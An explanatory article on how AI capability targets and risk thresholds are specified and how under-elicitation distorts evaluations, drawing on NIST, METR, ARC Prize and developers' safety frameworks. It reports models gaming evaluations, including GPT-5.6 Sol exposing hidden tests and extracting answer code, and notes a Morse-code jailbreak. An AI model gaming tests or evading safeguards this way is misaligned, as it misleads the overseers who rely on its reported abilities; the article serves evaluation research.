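# Specifying capability targets for AI systems, and when under-elicitation counts as failure

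## What are capability targets and elicitation?

A capability target is a stated level of ability against which people judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic assistant might require it to do as well as a junior doctor on a set of past cases. The developer of the assistant's underlying model might have promised, in a published safety policy, to add safeguards once the model could guide a novice through building a weapon. Checking either target requires a test, and the result depends partly on the tester's effort. A model that fails a task when asked one plain question may succeed when it also has a web browser, a calculator and several attempts. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators under-elicit when they do too little of this work and so measure less ability than the model could show under the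 conditions that matter.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark testing that calls elicitation "performance optimisation". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's call for comments on the draft, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invites comment on which terms the field should standardise.

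### Models and systems

Training produces a large set of numbers called weights. A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the fixed arrangement of computations that uses them. A model needs other software to give it inputs and pass on its outputs, so in practice people use a system, which is the model plus everything around it. The system includes the scaffold, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and repeated steps. It also includes the tools themselves, any safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, and a budget of time, money, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

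Official documents do not distinguish consistently between AI models and AI systems. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, with some double counting, and only 43 of "AI model". They traced most of the regulatory definitions back to the OECD, which broadened its notion of a model in 2022 and again in 2024. After these changes, the word could mean a component of a system, a representation of the outside world, or any mapping from inputs to outputs. They propose a distinction close to the one above, in which a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and a system adds other components, including an interface.

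Recital 97 of the EU AI Act similarly treats models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when something like a user interface is added. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it has an interface. But the safety chapter of the EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), uses "model" more broadly, so that it can include versions with different tools or different safeguards. Two people who agree that "the model failed the test" may therefore mean different things, one a set of weights and the other a finished product.

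The boundary can also determine who gets the blame. Sun and colleagues describe how a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

### What an evaluation measures

*Best Practice*, a guide for third-party testers, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that someone presents to a model. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The Network uses the term "measurement construct" for the abstract concept a tester wants to know about but can't measure directly. Capabilities such as mathematical reasoning are constructs, so the tester infers them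 from a model's answers to particular questions.

A capability also differs from a propensity, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The EU code lists the two separately, and it puts affordances, such as access to tools and computing power, in a third category. A model might be able to write working attack code but almost always refuse to. If an evaluator counts each refusal as a failed task, the model will get a low capability score because of its propensity to refuse.

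Every score therefore describes a model together with its test conditions, meaning everything the evaluator holds fixed besides the weights. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the capability is really a claim about one testing configuration. Its audit identified 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the testers had switched reasoning on. An estimated 52.5% of the audited abstracts framed their conclusions in terms of "AI" in general.

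Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the result with a made-up composite. Researchers test a small, cheap model on clinical diagnosis with no reasoning, no tools and no web search, and report in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably concludes the same. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies they audited with better models or settings, so their figures measure how often readers lack the information needed to interpret a failure. The share of reported failures that better testing would overturn remains unknown.

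### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines elicitation as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. Techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, and picking the best of several answers. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. If that is even roughly right, a tester who skips elicitation may in effect be assessing a much smaller model.

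Guidance differs on how far testers should go in eliciting capabilities. The AI Security Institute wants dangerous abilities tested at the upper limit, and the EU code similarly aims at the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The International Network's guide recommends elicitation to a level relevant to the tester's question, which need not be the upper bound. These positions are closer than they look, because the institute is concerned with misuse, while the Network is also writing for testers whose clients want to know how a product will ordinarily perform. The EU code covers both purposes. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

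Some notation makes the idea exact. Write $s(c)$ for the score a model gets under test conditions $c$, let $a$ be the conditions that the evaluator actually used, and let $C$ be the set of conditions that matter for the decision at hand. The elicitation gap is then

$$G = \max_{c \in C} s(c) - s(a)$$

and the evaluator has under-elicited whenever $G$ is above zero. Everything depends on $C$. For a bank's customer-service assistant it may contain a single configuration, the one the bank will run. For a model that criminals might misuse it contains whatever setups a capable criminal could afford.

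Nobody observes the maximum in that formula. Evaluators know only the best score reached so far, so any measured gap is a lower bound on the true one. This holds only if the best score isn't inflated. An evaluator who repeatedly adjusts prompts on the same questions can end up with settings that work on those questions and little else. The International Network warns that elicitation can mislead in this direction too, and it tells evaluators to report final results on a held-out set of items they did not use while adjusting the settings.

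### Performance targets and risk thresholds

A performance target is a level of ability that somebody wants the system to reach. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework or a law calls for extra safeguards. Testing has to serve both. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the purpose of testing as providing evidence that systems meet people's goals "while minimizing negative impacts". Those two aims correspond roughly to performance targets and risk thresholds.

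Under-elicitation lowers the measured score, so a system can score below a performance target or risk threshold that it could reach with better elicitation. With a performance target, the evaluator wrongly records a shortfall, and the developer may then spend money on unnecessary retraining, or a buyer may reject a product that would have done the job. With a risk threshold, the evaluator wrongly records that the model is below the specified level of danger, and the developer releases it without the safeguards that its own policy required.

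The second error is probably also harder to catch. A team that misses its performance target has a reason to try another prompt, but a team that stays under a risk threshold has received good news, and the result gives it no reason to check again.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A system can do a task if it does the task under some conditions within the range that matters. One genuine success is therefore enough to show that it can, while a failure rules out only the conditions that the evaluator tried. The International Network observes that an evaluator who uses a prompt that suits a model poorly learns little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

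The asymmetry matters in practice. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation techniques, reports numerous cases of researchers drawing out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's first release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a recent system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release. A tester who was refused after asking in plain English could easily have concluded that the system was unable to help. The same document says that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

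A model can pass a test without genuinely solving the task. It can guess the right option on a multiple-choice test or reproduce an answer from its training data. The International Network lists other ways, including looking up benchmark answers online, removing the checks that its code fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. A pass is good evidence of ability only after the evaluator has ruled these out, usually by reading the record of what the model did. One genuine success in a hundred attempts shows that the model can succeed, but not that anyone could rely on it.

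Nor are failures worthless. How much a failure counts depends on how likely the test was to catch the ability. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let $m$ be the chance that the test misses an ability that is there. Assume also that a model without the ability always fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed test is

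$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is one half. If a test finds nothing, the probability falls to one third when the test misses the ability half the time, and to about 9% when it misses the ability one time in ten. Evaluators seldom know $m$, because they would have to know how often their methods overlook abilities that nobody has yet found.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks, each of which requires finding a security flaw in a piece of software. The developer wants to sell the model to companies that protect their own networks, and has set a performance target of 60 tasks solved. Because attackers look for the same flaws, the developer's safety policy also sets a risk threshold of 65 tasks solved, above which the developer must restrict access to the model. These numbers are invented.

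| Test conditions | Tasks solved | Performance target (60) | Risk threshold (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40 | Missed | Not reached |
| Tools | 55 | Missed | Not reached |
| Tools and ten times the tokens | 70 | Met | Crossed |

An evaluator who stops at 55 will wrongly conclude that the model is too weak to sell or to worry about. It is good enough for the customers and has passed the point at which the developer promised to restrict it. The elicitation gap is at least 15 tasks and may be larger, since nobody has tried a hundred times the tokens. A safety margin would have helped only if it was more than ten tasks, because the evaluator's 55 is ten below the threshold.

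One verdict can be wrong while the other is right. If the evaluator's better setup had reached 62, the developer would have been right to call the performance target met but wrong about the threshold. The larger budget may also be relevant to only one of the targets. If customers will never pay for ten times the tokens, 55 is the correct figure for the product, and the model does miss its performance target. But an attacker targeting a single valuable victim might gladly pay for them, so 70 remains the relevant figure for the threshold.

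The example also assumes that the targets cover only these 100 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger population of such tasks, the score of 70 would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and sampling variation alone could explain the difference between 70 and 65.

Someone who later learns that the system solved 70 tasks will want to know why the evaluation found only 55. The problem may be the developer's target, since "60 tasks" with no stated budget could be read as either met or missed. It may be unclear whether an ability that appears only with ten times the tokens was the model's all along. The evaluator may also not have looked hard enough, which depends on whether a larger budget was an obvious thing to try or an expensive one that was unlikely to help. Who is responsible for the difference is a separate question, because a careful evaluator can miss an ability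 that nobody could reasonably have been expected to find, and a careless one can be lucky.

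## How do developers and evaluators decide what a system should be able to do?

The developer in the invented example set its targets at 60 and 65 tasks without giving a reason. Real developers usually set performance targets by forecasting a planned model's score or by announcing a goal in words. They set risk thresholds by starting from a harm and working back to the ability that would make it likely.

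### Forecasting a score

A developer can forecast a large model's score on a test by first training much smaller models. It runs each small model on the test, fits a curve to the way scores rise with the computing power used in training (compute), and extends the curve to the planned model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used this method to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

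Let $C$ be the training compute and $r$ a model's pass rate on a problem, meaning the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI assumed that, averaged over the problems,

$$-\operatorname{mean}(\log r) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

and estimated the constants $\alpha$ and $k$ from the small models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the left-hand side is 2 for a tiny model and 1 for a model with a thousand times the compute. After another thousandfold increase it should be 0.5. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean) would then have gone from 14% to 37% to 61%.

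OpenAI's forecasts were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. The forecasts also excluded the 15 hardest problems. Nobody can fit a curve to pass rates of zero, so the method works only for abilities that small models already show sometimes. Trends can also reverse. On the hindsight neglect task, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did well.

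Meta used a two-step version for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It first forecast how much probability the large model would give to correct answers, and then converted that into a forecast of accuracy. More recently OpenAI has promoted a measure that is closer to what training directly improves. Late in 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability limits. As People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* recounts, they suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token of a text with $n$ tokens, its perplexity is

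$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

Perplexity suits forecasting because it tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, but it is a poorer guide to what a finished system can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A forecast is still useful as a check, because if a new model performs much worse than forecast, something may have gone wrong in training, or the testers may have under-elicited it.

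### OpenAI's automated research intern

Some performance targets are not based on a curve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set two goals in October 2025: an assistant that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

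Much of the evidence OpenAI published concerns use. By mid-August, the median researcher by coding-agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Among tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

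That share doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition already has a human directing the work. But it is hard to see what share would, since the definition includes no success rate and no limit on interventions, and doesn't make clear whether the system must do most multi-day tasks or only some. The figure also covers tasks of four to eight hours, which is at most one working day, so it is weak evidence about tasks that take several days. OpenAI may well have such a system, but an outsider couldn't conclude that from these numbers.

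The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is more ambitious than the intern but no more precisely defined. The researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that Pachocki envisages "a whole research lab in a data center".

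### Writing the target down in detail

Software engineers have long written specifications to state what a program should do. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) proposes the same for machine-learning models. It uses "capability" to mean a fine-grained description of behaviour that people expect from a model, which is closer to a requirement than to an ability. Its main example is a system that detects pedestrians. Such a system could have excellent overall accuracy on photographs taken on sunny days and still miss people in wheelchairs. A developer following the proposal would list "recognises pedestrians in wheelchairs", "works in extreme weather" and "detects pedestrians of all ages" separately, then turn each into test cases. The developer might collect new photographs for the first, add rain to existing ones for the second, and sort existing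 ones by the pedestrians' age for the third.

An ordinary specification is a hard rule, and one violation counts as a bug. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't work for a model that learns from examples, because everyone expects it to make occasional mistakes. They would record a failure rate for each capability and look for capabilities on which the model systematically does badly. In one of their scenarios, a government engineer can't show classified satellite images to an outside team, but could describe the model's failures as capabilities and illustrate them with public images.

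Yang and colleagues also tested whether scores on such lists provide information that an overall score does not. They trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to judge whether Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products were positive. The versions had similar accuracy on those reviews but differed on ten other kinds of review, such as film and television. The researchers then scored every version on eight capabilities, including handling negation and comparison, and tested whether these scores helped predict accuracy on the new kinds. The capability scores helped significantly for five of the ten, and tended to help more where the new reviews were less like the old ones. Scores on random subsets of the reviews gave no similar improvement.

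This evidence is encouraging but modest, and it comes from a small model built for one task. The researchers chose test cases by keyword, and one of their negation tests covered more than half of all the reviews, so it showed little beyond the overall score. They had considered better methods but dropped them because of the manual work. A general-purpose model poses a further problem because people can ask it for almost anything, so no developer can list every expected behaviour.

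NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide, starts from intended use. It recommends that developers document the system's purpose, the settings where they expect it to be used, the tasks it will support and the limits of its knowledge. It also recommends that they define a scope of application that fits what the system can do, then measure performance under conditions similar to deployment. NIST leaves the required level of ability to the developer, so a hospital and a games company could both follow the framework and set very different targets.

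### From a threat model to a risk threshold

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including who would cause it and what obstacles they now face. Developers use threat models to set risk thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises stricter safeguards above a threshold and calls this an "if-then" commitment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows fairly clearly how a developer can derive capability thresholds for cyberattacks from the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI first defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It then considers what limits attackers today. Breaking into well-defended systems takes scarce skills and a lot of labour, so a model that supplied both would allow many more attacks. OpenAI therefore sets its High threshold at a model that removes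 existing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Its Critical threshold is for new kinds of threat. A model reaches it if it can, without human intervention, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only when it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal route to a harm, the harm must be severe, and evaluators must be able to measure abilities that closely track that harm. The harm must be one that people could not cause in the same way with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

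Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had begun revising the framework that August. The company was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when it rated its new security model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's documents about individual models call them CB-1 and CB-2, according to two secondary sources, *CB Threat Models* (a set of notes on those documents) and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes looking for the routes by which a model could cause severe harm, and then for the minimum ability a model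 would need to play a part. The table paraphrases both companies' weapons thresholds, using the September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework.

| Threshold | Who could use the model | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or leave the model to make a regulated or new biological one |
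| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios |

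The lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on nearly the same threat model, a novice trying to create a weapon, though Anthropic's also covers deploying it. DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm, which depends on the model's ability, how many people would try, and how often they would succeed. An evaluator would have to estimate the number of attempts and the success rate separately.

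"Significant help" also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the previous one, find only a small improvement every time, and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

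The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ more. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year of progress multiplies effective compute, which reflects both added hardware and better algorithms, by nine. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective compute by $9^2$, or 81. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

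OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, with a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. On Anthropic's example baseline, a full year at that speed would amount to a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough because the two baselines differ, but a company could apparently pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's. OpenAI also has an alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might be met sooner. DeepMind's acceleration level involves a substantial increase over historical rates, but DeepMind gives no multiple.

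These thresholds overlap with the research goals described earlier. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, which is close to an automated intern. Its Critical level is fully automated AI research, and under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would still have human supervisors, so it might stay below Critical, but probably not by much. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

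### From a target to a test

Outside evaluators often receive a target written by someone else. In its July 2026 best-practice guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to first state why they are running the evaluation. A company that screens job applicants might care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and these aims call for different measures. A tester interested in typical performance would report an average, while one assessing risk might report the worst case.

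The Network next recommends defining the measurement construct precisely and operationally, and stating what the definition leaves out. If the construct has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately or make sure that one doesn't distort the result for another. For instance, finding a security flaw and writing an attack that exploits it are different skills, and a single pass-or-fail score wouldn't show which of them a model lacks.

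Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. To defend it, an evaluator explains why each task belongs in the test, compares the test with others on the same subject, and discusses its limitations. The Network also suggests human or AI baselines, since a score of 10% may be good or poor depending on what a specialist would get. External validity is the extent to which results hold outside the test conditions. A benchmark can also fail because it is so easy that all the strong models score near the top, or because the answers were in the model's training data.

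OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold shows why these steps matter. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These figures are good evidence of an ability to find and exploit flaws. They are weaker evidence of an ability to do so "without human intervention", because people were using the model, and two pieces of software are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI may have had better evidence for its rating, but the counts alone measure a related capability rather than the one the threshold describes.

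The wording can also shift. When OpenAI placed an earlier model, Astra, at the Critical level in September 2026, the company's *Path to Astra* described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly easier to meet than a condition of no human intervention. The looser wording errs towards caution here because it leads to more safeguards, but loosening a performance target in the same way would favour the company.

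### Developers who mark their own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI itself set the research intern goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The same objection applies to risk thresholds, where more is at stake. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations behind its thresholds.

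OpenAI can partly defend its definition. Heaven's March 2026 article already described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, so the company did not choose that length after seeing its results. But the same description called the intern "autonomous", while the September definition has a human directing it. The March wording may just have been loose, but the published evidence is weakest on autonomy.

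In May 2026, Anthropic changed its CB-2 risk threshold. The old version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic regards this as a clarification, and Anthropic says in its own summary that the revision tracks the threat model better. Both may be true, and a threshold derived from a threat model should change when people understand the threat better. But a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its specialist could plausibly have met the old wording and not the new one, and Anthropic, which decided on the change, benefits from a higher threshold.

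The best evidence against the view that companies assess their own models leniently is that these assessments sometimes disrupt their own research. After early signs in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so this figure overstates the overall loss, but the decision did disrupt research on the company's most capable model.

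Outside assessors would answer this complaint more directly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. But their first assignments mostly concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and none is to decide whether a model has reached a capability target. Anthropic goes further in principle, arguing that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. It admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

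Shared standards would at least stop each company from choosing its own measure, which is part of the case for OpenAI's perplexity proposal. But a shared measure helps little if each company applies it to its own systems in private. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

### Targets that are easy to score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who decide to grade automatically tend to favour whatever a machine can score, so a convenient proxy may unintentionally replace the ability they cared about. For example, a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods is much easier to mark than an experiment, so evaluators may use the test even if the threat model is about experiments.

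Developers' documents contain signs of this drift. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields in which fast progress could be dangerous, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable. It assigns some worrying abilities, such as acting for long periods without human direction, to a research category with weaker consequences, partly because it cannot yet measure them rigorously.

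Still, if nobody can measure a threshold, nobody has grounds to say that a model has crossed it, and a developer under commercial pressure will probably decide that the model has not. Anthropic's second reason for starting with AI research is that progress there could quickly bring on the other threats. The danger is forgetting that a measurable threshold is a proxy for something larger.

The research intern again illustrates the difference. The 3.1 agent-workdays are easy to count, but as eWeek notes, they measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI concedes that such indicators are hard to interpret, and that measures closer to actual research progress are harder to develop and validate. The Network advises evaluators to justify using automatic grading and to check the grades against human judgement on a representative sample.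 For an automated researcher, that would mean asking experienced scientists to assess a representative sample of its multi-day projects, including the ones that failed. This would be slow and expensive, which is why the easier measures are attractive.

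## What must a target state before anyone can say it was missed?

Many capability targets are worded as loosely as OpenAI's "research intern" target. One engineer might take the claim that a model "can do a day of software work" to mean that it usually finishes an eight-hour job alone. Another might be satisfied if it finished one such job after twenty attempts, with a programmer correcting it. They could both read the same results correctly and still disagree about whether the model had met the target.

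A target has to specify the tasks, what counts as success, how reliably the model must succeed, the scaffold, the budget, and who will be using the model. The tasks come first because the other five have no meaning without them. But recent evaluations show that changing one of those five can change whether the model meets the target, even when the tasks stay the same.

### Tasks and reliability

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a software task AI agents can complete by running them on a suite of tasks and comparing them with people who did the same work. Its original suite had 170 tasks, but only 14 would take a person eight hours or more, so anyone who used it to decide whether a model could do a day's work was relying on those 14. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. Its estimates for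 several models changed, which METR attributes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the test contains only Yuan vases, his success is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, a model's success on tidy, self-contained programming tasks may be little evidence of how well it would do at a day's work repairing an old, badly documented program.

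METR summarises its results as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, the highest METR had recorded. Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

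Both figures come from one curve, which METR fits to the successes and failures. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply that $b$ is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The model should then complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It would meet a target of 40% on a day's work and narrowly miss one of 50%. If the target were 99%, the formula would give a time horizon of about seven seconds. Nobody should trust the curve that far out, but it does suggest that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours could still fail sometimes on very short tasks.

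The required reliability can also change which model looks better. METR put the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 32 minutes, slightly longer than that of Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon at 50%.

A programmer who checks every result and throws away the bad ones may be happy with a 50% success rate. A company that lets an agent change its payment system overnight needs a far higher one. For dangerous abilities the required rate may be much lower, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities a single success could be cause for concern.

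### What counts as success

Software tasks often come with automatic tests, but a model can pass them without doing the work, which makes it harder to tell whether the model succeeded. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some intermediate submissions, for instance, the model included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

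METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose the target for GPT-5.6 had been to complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, with 50% reliability. By METR's central estimates, the model missed the target if cheating counts as failure, but met it if cheating attempts are excluded or counted as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

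METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Each way of scoring has a bias. METR's standard rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the shortcut as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

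The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the target is for. A company that buys a coding agent wants working software, so it should count cheating as failure even if the model could have done the job properly. But someone who wants to know whether an agent can break out of its restrictions should pay close attention to the cheating, since it shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in its surroundings. Whoever sets the target needs to choose the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the one that gives the preferred answer.

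Success conditions can also go wrong for mundane reasons. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update. Only the format of its code had changed, and the scoring method could not process the new format.

### The scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score reflects how efficiently a player uses its moves compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. If someone had set a target of 90% without naming a scaffold, Astra would have missed it with the first and met it with the second, on the same set of games.

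The scaffolds differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the history becomes long, it uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so the model can still use its earlier work.

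Neither extra reasoning nor extra spending explains the gap. With reasoning set to "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had criticised the generic scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned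 on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI concluded that people who compare models should use these settings, because ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, run that way.

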